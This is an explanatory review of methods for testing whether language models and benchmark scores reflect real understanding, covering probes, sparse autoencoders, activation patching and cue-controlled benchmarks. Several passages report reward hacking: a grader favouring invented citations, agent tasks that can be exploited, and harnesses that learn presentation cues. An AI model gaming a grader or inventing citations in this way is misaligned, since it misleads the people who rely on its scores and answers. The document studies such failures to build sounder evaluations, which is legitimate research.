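The model's activations were identical in both conditions because only the labels changed. The retraction rate therefore measures how much the probe's boundary moved. The boundary between true and other statements hardly depends on how the invented statements are labelled, but this does not show that the model's representations are stable.

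In a second experiment the text did change. Dies and colleagues placed 100 fictional or invented statements before each true one and asked the model whether the true statement was true, false or neither. These are the median retraction rates in two of the domains:

| Statements placed first | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling patterns like real terms | 51% | 49% |
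| Invented, with spelling patterns like fictional terms | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within the fiction | 17% | 29% |

This instability is in the models, since no probe was involved. However, "neither true nor false" counted as a retraction, so the 100 statements about things that don't exist may only have made some models' answers more cautious. Only the second experiment changed anything the model computed, although Dies and colleagues treat both as versions of the same perturbation. A direct test of the model's representations would keep one probe fixed, add the same statements to the text and check whether the activations cross the probe's boundary.

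Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem. These small networks rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which had up to about 131,000 entries in the study by Li, Srinivas and colleagues. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, so the list of active features describes what the vector contains.

GPT-4.1 mini generated 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Depending on the model and dictionary, 66–73% of the most active features stayed the same. Deliberately chosen single-token changes could alter the set of most active features much more.

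This kind of overlap can exaggerate a small change. Suppose a text activates four features with strengths 5, 4, 0.3 and 0.2. After a synonym swap, the two strong features are unchanged, but two other features have replaced the weak ones at the same strengths. The overlap is 50%, while the cosine similarity between the two sets of feature strengths is 0.997. Something like this may have happened in the study, because none of the strongest features the researchers tracked switched off after a synonym swap. Weighting features by strength would make the score less sensitive to weak ones.

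To find out whether the model's own representations had changed, Li, Srinivas and colleagues trained probes directly on its activations. Each probe looked for one property, such as whether a headline was about business. The deliberate attacks raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points, which suggests that most of the instability came from the autoencoder. But the probes tested only one broad yes/no property per dataset, and that property could remain readable even if much else in the vector had changed. Tests on synthetic vectors with known features would check the autoencoder more directly.

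### Paraphrases and text embeddings

Text embedding models output a single vector for each text, which search engines and other programs use directly. A poor test result therefore usually comes from the model itself, although classification tasks add a small classifier that could also cause one.

*PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) tests these vectors by having Gemma 3 27B paraphrase the texts of existing benchmarks each time the test runs. It covers 20 datasets and 25 languages, with six runs per dataset. In the similarity tasks, the score is 100 times the rank correlation between the vectors' cosine similarities and human ratings of how close two sentences are in meaning.

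This score avoids some of the problems with raw cosines because it depends only on the order of the pairs, not on whether the cosines range from 0.9 to 1 or from 0 to 1. A model that gave every text the same vector couldn't rank the pairs at all.

Across five embedding models, paraphrasing lowered the similarity score by an average of 3.9 points. The change ranged from a loss of 10.5 points on one dataset to a gain of 0.5 on a dataset of long texts. The average loss was 2.7 points across seven types of English task and 1.2 across six multilingual ones. Larger models weren't more stable. The Qwen3 embedding model lost 4.2 points with 0.6 billion parameters and 5.0 with 8 billion.

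Some of the loss may come from the paraphrases. People checked samples in eight languages and gave them an average of 4.05 out of 5 for similarity to the original, but only 70% of the Hausa sample met the researchers' minimum of 3. For English, only language models checked the paraphrases. The benchmark scores the paraphrased pairs against human ratings of the original pairs. If a paraphrase changes a sentence's meaning slightly, the old rating may no longer fit, and even a perfect embedding model would lose points.

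In an initial analysis of one dataset, Frank and Afli found that paraphrasers that changed more of the text tended to cause larger losses. Scores from different paraphrasers are therefore not directly comparable.

### Directions that follow meaning

*Invariant Atoms* measures how a model's internal vectors move when a sentence is paraphrased and when its meaning is changed. For each of 1,400 starting sentences, a language model wrote about 24 paraphrases and 21 versions with a different meaning. Ahtesham and Zhong then trained 256 directions, or "atoms", in the vectors of each of seven open models. They trained the atoms to reproduce the movement caused by a change of meaning, with at most 32 atoms at a time, while responding as little as possible to paraphrases.

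Their selectivity score projects each movement onto the chosen directions and divides the squared length for meaning changes by the squared length for paraphrases. This inverts and squares the movement ratio, so scores above 1 are good. The vectors in the marble example would score 9 if the directions captured all of their movement.

Across the seven models, the learned directions scored between 1.05 and 2.05, while random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.86. Because random directions favour no part of the vector, their scores roughly describe the whole vector. They show that paraphrases generally moved the vectors further than changes of meaning did. The stability of the learned directions therefore doesn't extend to the model's full representation. The model must contain these directions for training to find them, but showing that it uses them requires an intervention such as activation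 patching.

Edit size probably explains part of the low score for random directions. One starting question was "How is battery storage characterized in renewable energy?" A paraphrase began "What's the deal with", while a change of meaning only replaced "battery" with "capacitor". Ahtesham and Zhong also tested two of the models on 210 pairs from an external collection, in which both kinds of edit are small:

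| Edits | Directions | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data | Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Main data | Learned | 1.63 | 1.27 |
| External pairs | Random | 1.32 | 1.54 |
| External pairs | Learned | 1.61 | 1.68 |

On the external pairs, even random directions score above 1. Learned directions still score higher, but by 0.29 and 0.14 instead of 0.92 and 0.59. The two collections differ in more than edit size, so edit size may not explain the whole change. The small remaining advantage is uncertain because the 210 pairs come from only 21 queries.

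The score also depends on which model made the edits. For Gemma 2 9B, directions learned from edits by a Qwen model scored 8.94 on other edits by the same Qwen model but 2.79 on edits by a Mistral model.

A high selectivity score can also come from a denominator close to zero. When Ahtesham and Zhong let the directions vary with the text, the score reached 40.6 in one model, but the relative error in reproducing the meaning changes was 0.97, barely better than the 1.0 from predicting no movement. The score is therefore informative only alongside this error.

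The averages also combine very different kinds of change. On the external pairs, replacing the action in a sentence, such as "hunting" with "sleeping", scored between 2.26 and 4.02, while replacing one thing with another scored only 0.65 to 1.15. Whether the lower scores are a weakness depends on the task. In a question about battery storage, swapping the battery for a capacitor changes the right answer, but in the marble problem, swapping the marbles for washers leaves it at 7.

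## Testing whether the model uses the stable representation

Suppose a probe can decode the price of a pen from a model's activations in every rewording of a word problem. The representation of the price is then stable, but the model may still get its answer from something else. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the probe may have learned to detect a property that is merely correlated with the price, or later layers may never use the information the probe decodes.

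Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap in Gemma-2-9B, using a probe for whether a statement is true. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, removed small groups of features, and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False". Removing features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's output switched 13–27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe switched 6%, and removing random features switched 1%. The difference between the first two results was smaller on statements not used to choose the features, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

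### Activation patching

To find out whether a model uses some of its activations, researchers can change them and see what happens to the answer. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component, such as a layer's output at one token.
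2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it normally completes with "Rome".
3. During this second run, replace the same component's activations with the saved ones and let the later layers continue from there.

If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activations were enough to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the model may not use those activations, or it may also hold the same information elsewhere. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that researchers therefore repeat the test across many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

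### Swapping a price between two problems

An interchange intervention uses the same operation to test a hypothesis about how a model calculates. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores their sum in a certain place, and then adds the third. On the input 1, 2, 3, the network answers 6. The intervention runs this input again but replaces the contents of that place with those from a run on 4, 5, 6, where the stored sum should be 9. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12.

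The same can be done with two word problems:

*Maya buys 3 pens at $2 each and a bag for $1. How much does she pay?* (3 × 2 + 1 = 7)

*Ingrid buys 4 pens at $5 each and a bag for $6. How much does she pay?* (4 × 5 + 6 = 26)

If we copy the representation of the pen's price from Ingrid's problem into Maya's, the answer to Maya's problem should become 3 × 5 + 1 = 16, although its text still says $2. Other answers would suggest that the copied activations hold something else:

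| What the copied activations hold | Answer to Maya's problem |
|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | 7 |
| The number of pens | 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 |
| The price of the bag | 3 × 2 + 6 = 12 |
| The price of a pen | 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 |
| The total for the pens | 20 + 1 = 21 |
| The final answer | 26 |

The designer has to choose numbers that make all these answers different. The layer also matters because, by the later layers, other tokens' representations may already contain the price, and replacing it at its own token would then come too late.

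A second swap tests stability. If we copy the price activations from a rewording of Maya's own problem, where a pen still costs $2, the answer should stay at 7. Copying activations that the model ignores would also leave the answer at 7, so this test is informative only if the swap with Ingrid's problem gives 16.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured it in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to say "yes" only if an amount of money fell within a given range. It could do this by comparing the amount with each limit or by measuring the amount's distance from the midpoint, and we can't tell which from the model's answers alone.

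Swapping internal representations between problems can test how the model reaches its answer. Suppose the range is $2 to $6 and the amount is $1.50, so the answer is "no". If the model checks each limit separately, copying the representation of "above the lower limit" from another problem should change the answer to "yes". Two hypotheses based on checking limits predicted the results of swaps at least as accurately as Alpaca did the task (85%), compared with about 50% for randomly chosen directions. The midpoint hypothesis, and another in which the model stores the range as a unit, peaked at about 72%, compared with a random baseline of about 60%.

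### Patching failed rewordings

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, applied patching to a perturbation test. They paired 677 grade-school math problems with harmless variants, 341 with new names and 336 with numbers in another format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". The flip rates below count only changes from right to wrong, as a share of all pairs:

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
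|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, new names | 23.5% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| Flip rate, new number formats | 43.8% | 63.1% | 39.6% |
| Flip rate, all pairs | 33.5% | 45.1% | 28.8% |
| Failures repaired by patching | 43 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| AUC of the divergence index | 0.593 | 0.679 | 0.560 |

Number formats have a surprisingly large effect. If 63.1% of Mistral's answers went from right to wrong, its accuracy must have fallen from at least 63.1% to at most 36.9%, so it is worth checking whether the grader misread some answers. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and in Golsefid's test, formatting changes barely affected the newer o4-mini.

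For 60 failures per model, Han and colleagues took the tokens that differed between the two versions of the problem and replaced their activations with those from the original, one layer at a time. This repaired 43 of Llama's failures and none of Qwen's. The researchers conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow part of the network, while those of the other two models spread across many layers. However, each failure had about 30 chances to be repaired, one per layer, and deleting parts of the network also restored many answers. In Qwen, 29 of the 60 failures disappeared when the researchers deleted the feed-forward part of some layer (the part that processes each token separately). Some wrong answers may therefore be so unstable that almost any disturbance can correct them. Patching in activations from an unrelated problem would show how many of Llama's 43 repairs happened for this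 reason.

The divergence index in the table measures internal stability. At each layer, Han and colleagues converted the activations into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the probabilities for the original and the variant. The index is the share of layers, after the first disagreement, at which this divergence grows. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with a failure has a higher index than a randomly chosen pair without one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

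Failures had a higher index on average in all three models, but even Mistral's 0.679 is too low to predict individual failures reliably. A benchmark that replaced its behavioural scores with this index would misjudge many items. The divergence itself distinguished failures much more clearly at Mistral's last layer, where it was almost ten times larger for them. But the last layer directly determines the next token, so measuring there is almost the same as measuring behaviour.

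### A readable count and a wrong answer

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated the word ten times. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. But a probe trained on the 1B model's activations could predict the count at every layer after the input layer, explaining more than 99% of the count's variation.

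Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to feed-forward blocks near the end of the network. In the 1B model, one block made 8 the leading answer for lists of 8 to 15 words. Deleting it changed the answer from 8 to 16 for lists of 12 and 15 words, but left it at 8 for lists of 9 to 11. In the 3B model, replacing a similar block's output with an average value changed the answer for lists of 10 words from 14 to 11, and gave the correct answer for lists of 11. The blocks contribute to the errors, but disabling them doesn't reliably make the models answer correctly.

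Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the count correctly but fail to pass it on. A simpler explanation is that the probe could have read the position of the last token. Its 13 prompts contained between 3 and 15 repeated words, so a longer list also meant a longer prompt, and position would have indicated the count even if the model had not counted. Adding different amounts of text before the list would separate position from count. A stronger test would be an interchange intervention that copies the supposed count from a list of nine into a list of twelve and checks whether the answer becomes 9.

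The 3B model's answer also depended on wording. For the same ten apples, five versions of the instruction produced 14, 8, 8, 10 and 10. Putting commas between the words corrected the answer in that model but not in the 1B model.

### How wording shifts a model's stance

*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) used patching on questions with no correct answer. Four models rated their agreement with 239 policy statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Four kinds of rewrite, such as putting a statement in the passive voice, kept its meaning, and two reversed it.

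A flip here means the model's stance changed when it should have stayed the same, or stayed the same when it should have reversed. Among pairs in which the model took a clear side both times, flip rates ranged from 3.5% to 27.0% for Gemma-3-4B and from 0% to 14.3% for Qwen3-14B, depending on the rewrite. The larger models flipped less but also took a clear side less often.

The researchers then copied activations from the original statement into the run on the rewrite, at the last token of the prompt. Copying a whole layer's output from the middle or later layers brought the ratings close to those for the original. Copying only the attention or feed-forward part had a much weaker effect.

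The last layer's output at the last token determines the rating, so copying it must restore the original ratings completely. The informative part of the result is how early the restoration begins. Huang and colleagues say they found places where a patch is sufficient, not where the shift originates. For the reversed statements, they patched pairs in which the model had correctly changed its stance, and the layer profile looked broadly the same as for unwanted changes. The profile therefore doesn't distinguish a model that responds to meaning from one that responds to wording.

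### Objections to patching

A patch can put a model into a state that no real text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all of a model's natural states lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0), and that they include (1, 0) and (0, 1). A patch that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 away from (0, 0). This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it could activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training an intervention to stay close to natural states, without losing accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model.

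Makelov and colleagues raise a more specific problem with patches along a single direction. Their toy network turns an input x into three values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output therefore equals x, and the first value has no effect on it. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two values equally, changes the values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch worked by switching on a value that is normally 0, although the result makes it look as if the patch found where the network stores its input.

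They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands over some milk, the model names Mary as the person who receives it. The researchers searched for directions that would make it prefer "John":

| What they copied | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers switched | Loss after removing the part later layers can't read |
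|---|---|---|---|
| A whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% | Not applicable |
| A direction found within it | 46.7% | 4.2% | 13.5% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% | 127.5% |

The residual stream is the running total of the layers' outputs. A loss above 100% means that, on average, the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one. The direction in the feed-forward layer is suspicious because copying the whole layer had no such effect, and most of the direction's effect came from a part that later layers can't read. The direction in the residual stream passed the second check.

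Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that switching 4.2% of answers is a failure to find anything, not a convincing illusion. They also criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues agree that such directions are common, but regard them as an ordinary part of how networks represent information.

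They also argue that the check can reject genuine directions. In the toy network, they patch along the third value, which does carry the input, and remove the part that doesn't affect the output. The output then reaches only 1.8 instead of 5, because they leave the remaining direction shorter than unit length. Rescaling it to unit length gives 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction. The example is too small to settle whether the check works.

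Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested these concerns by planting hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on ordinary test prompts. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine successes did, so distance from natural states is a poor warning sign. When Liu and Chen searched for an effective direction on this task, 81–100% of the successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, except when every unit in a pathway stayed within its normal range.

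In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range, and none of the successful whole-vector swaps did. Checking for out-of-range units caught 80–94% of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism when planted units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed within it. Whole-vector swaps are therefore a safer starting point than directions found by search, although they could still work through an unusual combination of normal values.

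### What to report

A perturbation benchmark that makes claims about a model's internal workings should report its behaviour, its internal stability, and an intervention that links them. For the pen problems, that would mean:

| Measure | Result to report | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Joint score on rewordings and price changes | Harmless edits of the same size |
| Internal stability | How far the price's representation moves under each kind of edit | Distance between unrelated problems |
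| Intervention | Share of price swaps that give the predicted answer | Swaps from rewordings, and swaps of unrelated activations |

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) adds a useful measure, the gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's own accuracy on the same items. If the probe is right on 95% of items and the model on 70%, the gap is 25 points. The probe must also give the opposite answer when an edit reverses the correct one, and control probes must score no better than chance. The layer to probe is chosen using a separate set of items, so the test items can't influence the choice.

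Interventions take far more resources than probes, so *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) suggests using probes to decide where to intervene. The intervention is still necessary, because in the paper's experiments a probe found usable information in two image-and-text models, but intervening at the same layers had the intended effect in only one.

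Some models may also flip too rarely for a patching study. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) built a separate collection of flips to study because only 0.16% of the pairs in a standard test set flipped. Such a collection helps explain failures, but the benchmark's flip rate has to come from the original, unselected pairs.

If a model's weights aren't public, outside testers can usually report only its behaviour. Where all three measures are available, the behavioural score should still determine whether a model passes, because a stable representation doesn't help a user who gets the wrong price.

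## Checking the benchmark on solvers whose method is known

Anyone can see how a ten-line program solves the marble problem by reading it, without activation patching. Designers can therefore use such programs to test the benchmark before running it on language models, checking that a program that works out the answers scores high and that programs that take shortcuts score low. If a keyword rule can pass, a language model's pass is weak evidence that the model works out the answers.

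### A set of reference solvers

Take a family with four versions of the marble problem: the original, the rewording in which 5 marbles go missing, the version in which Maya finds 5, and one in which she starts with 14 and loses 5. The correct answers are 7, 7, 17 and 9. If every family in a benchmark followed this pattern, five simple solvers would score as follows:

| Solver | Its answers | Items right | Families fully right |
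|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads the story and computes the answer | 7, 7, 17, 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Always subtracts | 7, 7, 7, 9 | 75% | 0% |
| Subtracts if it sees "lost", otherwise adds | 7, 17, 17, 9 | 75% | 0% |
| Repeats the answer to the most similar published problem | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 50% | 0% |
| Computes the answers in 60% of families, always subtracts in the rest | Depends on the family | 90% | 60% |

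The program should read the same text the models read, because a program that reads the numbers stored in a template only checks the formula. If it fails an item, the fault is in the program, the item, the answer key or the grader.

The next three solvers take shortcuts, and the designer can write more from cues found by word counts and partial-input tests. One example is a classifier that sees only the answer options. The designer should train it on some templates and test it on others, because otherwise it may memorise the templates.

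These solvers also show what each edit contributes. Without the "found" version, the solver that always subtracts would get every family right. Removing the version with 14 marbles wouldn't let any of the three pass, because that version is meant to distinguish subtraction from recall of a memorized answer.

Programs behave more regularly than language models, so the set should also include a language model with a planted shortcut. The designer could train two copies of a small model on word problems. In the first copy's training data, "yesterday" would appear in 90% of the subtraction problems and 10% of the addition problems. In the second copy's, it would appear in half of each. If the first copy learned the cue, it should score lower than the second on the benchmark. Models don't learn every cue in their training data (BERT ignored one of the strongest cues in MNLI), so the designer would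 need to check separately whether the first copy learned this one, using problems where "yesterday" points to the wrong operation.

Graders should be checked the same way. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a scoring model only on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works exist. It scored the answers of models trained to follow instructions higher than those of base models 86% of the time, although the trained models invented far more citations. Holding the number of citations constant showed that the scorer was rewarding quantity. Naboulsi also describes an audit of 1,968 tasks for AI agents, 16% of which were exploitable. For benchmarks of that kind, the reference set should include programs that try to satisfy the grader without doing the task.

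### Conditions for passing

The designer should write down three conditions before running any solver:

1. No shortcut solver gets more than a set share of families fully right.
2. The causal solver fails no more than a set share.
3. As a mixed solver uses the cue in more families, its score falls at every step.

Random guessing limits how low the ceiling on shortcut solvers can be set. With four yes/no items per family, a guesser gets about 6% of families fully right, so a 5% ceiling would require more items per family or more answer options.

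A program that uses the right method should get every item right, but a language model that reasons correctly still makes mistakes. If it gets each item wrong 5% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 0.95⁴ = 81% of four-item families fully right. A solver that gets 75% of items right, also with independent errors, gets 0.75⁴ = 32% of families fully right. The solver that always subtracts also gets 75% of items right, but it gets no families fully right because each one contains an item designed to break its rule. A shortcut that none of the edits are designed to break can therefore score much higher.

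Larger families separate the two independent solvers better, but only up to a point:

| Items per family | Solver with 5% slips | Solver right on 75% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 56% |
| 4 | 81% | 32% |
| 8 | 66% | 10% |
| 16 | 44% | 1% |

The gap is about 56 points at eight items and 43 at sixteen, because the careful solver's slips add up.

For the third condition, suppose the solver with 5% slips switches to always subtracting in some of the four-item families:

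| Share of families in which it always subtracts | Items right | Families fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 81% |
| 10% | 93% | 73% |
| 25% | 90% | 61% |
| 50% | 85% | 41% |
| 100% | 75% | 0% |

Both scores fall steadily, but the all-correct score falls four times as fast. A benchmark with too few families could still miss the step from 81% to 73%. The number of families needed per solver is about

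n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 81% and 73%, this gives 7.84 × 0.351/0.0064, or about 430 families. Detecting the cue in 25% of families would take about 77, and detecting it in 5% of families about 1,600.

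The formula assumes that the two solvers answer independent samples of families. In a validation, both can answer the same families, and the mixed solver can reuse the causal solver's answers wherever it doesn't follow the cue. The mixed solver can then fail families that the causal solver passes but never pass one that the causal solver fails, so about 100 families are enough to detect the 10% mixture. Two real language models make mistakes on different families, so testing them on the same families reduces the number needed by less. In either case, families made from the same template provide less information than independent ones.

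A null result from an underpowered test is easy to misread. One of Naboulsi's comparisons had 73% power with twelve models, so it would have missed a real effect of the expected size about a quarter of the time. Adding three more models raised the power to 83%, and the effect still didn't appear.

### Planted cues in Syn-Ledger

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, built the benchmark Syn-Ledger around cues that they control. In each of its 320 tasks, an AI agent (a language model with search and file tools) must calculate a number from accounting records. Two of the twelve documents it can search contain the amounts it needs, and the other ten are decoys with the wrong period, the wrong organisation, a cancelled entry or a similar fault.

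The documents vary in five ways unrelated to the question: filename, folder depth, search rank, position of the key records in the file, and file format. In the balanced version, one evidence document shares its settings with five decoys, while the other evidence document and the remaining five decoys have the opposite settings. Every combination of settings appears equally often in each block of 32 tasks. A solver therefore can't find the evidence from any of these features, alone or in combination.

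In the tilted version, seven-eighths of the evidence documents have the favourable setting of each feature, such as a short filename, while the decoys stay evenly split. A document with a short filename is then evidence 26% of the time, and one with a long filename only 5% of the time. Both figures are 17% in the balanced version.

Zhu and colleagues checked the construction before using it. A program calculated every answer twice, once from the underlying records and once from the finished documents, and the two had to agree. It repeated this check after removing each cue and after each of five placebo edits, which changed details such as line endings and trailing spaces. To prove that a solver needs both evidence documents, they replaced each one in turn and confirmed that the correct answer changed. They also rejected any task whose answer appeared as a number in the text.

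They then used Syn-Ledger to study attempts to improve an agent's harness, which is the prompts, search rules and other software around the language model. A coding agent rewrote the harness to raise its score on the tilted version. These are the scores on 208 tasks kept for the final test:

| Harness | Tilted version | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| Improved by HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% |
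| Improved by CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% |

HarnessEvolve, an existing method, improved the score by 11.7 points on the tilted version but by only 3.0 on the balanced one. The final tasks were new to it, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the difference. CHASE, which Zhu and colleagues propose, uses a second agent to look for changes in presentation that eliminate an improvement, and later harnesses have to keep their gains under those changes. CHASE's gain was larger on the balanced version.

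The original harness's 67-point drop doesn't measure only reliance on cues, because the balanced tasks also take more work. The agent can make six calls to open a file, and each call returns three of the file's six records. In every balanced task, one evidence document has its key records in the second half, so reading the key records in both documents takes at least three calls. Two calls are enough in three-quarters of the tilted tasks. Comparing gains over the original harness, as Zhu and colleagues do, allows for some of this difference. A scripted causal solver with the same tool limits would measure the extra difficulty directly.

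### Internal measures with a known right answer

Measures of internal representations are harder to check, because nobody knows exactly which features a real language model uses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) therefore generated artificial activation vectors from 16,384 known features. After training sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as combinations of features) on these vectors, Chanin could calculate how well each autoencoder had recovered the true features.

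The test set contained 35 trained autoencoders, three with scrambled parts, and a perfect one built from the true features. Some tasks served as negative controls because they concerned features that the autoencoders had no room to learn. Chanin then checked three published quality scores:

| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a classifier can recognise a concept from a few features | Mostly rose with true quality |
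| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing features harms one classifier and spares related ones | No correlation with true quality at the usual setting |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing features cures a classifier of a planted bias | Ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones |

When the last test removed 500 features instead of the usual 10, its correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. Even sparse probing, at its usual setting, barely separated the trained autoencoders on the simplest tasks. Almost all of them were over 99% accurate, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 on a scale where the perfect autoencoder scores 1.

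Repeating a measurement wouldn't have revealed these faults, since a score can be highly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. A score that ranks the perfect autoencoder below a third of the trained ones has a serious problem, though Chanin notes that success on artificial data doesn't prove that a score works on real language models.

The movement ratio, which divides how far rewordings move a representation by how far answer-changing edits move it, could go through the same test. Suppose a rewording moves an artificial vector 1 unit along a wording coordinate, while a change of answer moves it 0.5 units along that coordinate and s units along a separate meaning coordinate. The ratio is then 1/√(0.25 + s²), which is 0.49 when s is 2, 0.89 when s is 1, and 2 when s is 0. It gets steadily worse as the vector responds less to meaning, as it should. CKA could fail this test because it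 ignores any shift that all the problems share.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model that fails a sound benchmark may lack an ability, or it may never have seen anything like the edited items in training. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, distinguish the two by training the model a little further on a small number of edited items. They then test it on new edited items and on the original test set:

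| Result of the extra training | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It does well on edited items and stays good on originals | The first training set lacked such items | Sentences with "and true is true" added |
| Neither score changes | The model has a weakness that a little data can't fix | Spelling errors |
| It gets worse on originals | The edited items follow a different pattern, possibly a cue | Sentence pairs about quantities |

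All the examples in the table are natural language inference tasks. Adding "and true is true" to a sentence lowered the accuracy of ESIM, one of the models, but further training on 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap. Those examples were equal to less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set.

Training on a hundred examples also closed the whole gap on the quantity problems. This is suspicious because a model is unlikely to learn numerical reasoning from so few examples. Liu and colleagues traced the result to a shortcut in the test. In 35% of its items, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those items had the same label. A program with three rules scored over 80%. Running a cue-only solver before releasing the test would have exposed the problem.

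The models in that study are obsolete, but later work has found similar side effects in newer ones. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) trained RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples of reasoning about tables. The model improved on difficult altered items but got worse on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the possibility that such training teaches a model the cues in the challenge set.

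A model that improves on edited items without getting worse on the originals may still have learned a new shortcut, as BERT probably did after training on HANS-like examples. Training and testing on different edits helps guard against this. For example, a model could train on marble problems that change "lost" to "found" and be tested on problems that change "gave away" to "received". The training examples also need balanced answers, because if they all have the same answer, the model may learn only to give that answer.

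### Shortcuts that nobody listed

A solver can get all four items in the marble family right by subtracting if it sees "lost" or "went missing" and adding otherwise. None of the reference solvers in the first table uses this rule, so the validation would not detect it. The designer could add a version in which 5 marbles roll down a drain, but someone could then add "roll down" to the solver's list of phrases. To estimate roughly how many shortcuts still work, the designer can hold back a few shortcut solvers and test them only after the edits are final. If two of five held-back solvers pass, the designer has probably missed other shortcuts too.

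Removing one known cue leaves the same uncertainty. In *TRACTA* (Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo, 2026), models look for patterns in simulated sequences of events. Models could have inferred the answer from the names of places and targets, so the researchers rename them in every simulation. Simple solvers could still predict some answers, and the researchers say that renaming doesn't rid the benchmark of shortcuts.

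An automated search can find cues that the designer didn't plant. On questions about company filings, the second agent in CHASE added a field to every search result stating that the passage boundary had moved by ten lines. The text stayed the same, yet the improved harness lost 12.2 points of its gain over the original. It lost 9.8 points on a fresh set of questions, which made chance a less likely explanation. With an earlier proposed change, the harness had lost 4.4 points on the first set and none on the second. A search that tries many changes will find some that appear harmful by chance, so its results need to be checked on fresh questions.

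Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a more general reason to expect gaps. Exams work for people, they argue, because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write it wrongly. A few questions can therefore rule out every likely human misunderstanding, and they call such a set of questions a keystone. Let F be the set of rules that people might follow and f* the correct one. A set of questions S is a keystone if

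f in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

and no smaller set would do. The conclusion holds only for rules in F. A language model may follow a rule outside it, get every question in S right, and still be wrong elsewhere. Reference solvers have the same limitation, because a benchmark that all of them fail rules out only the rules they follow.

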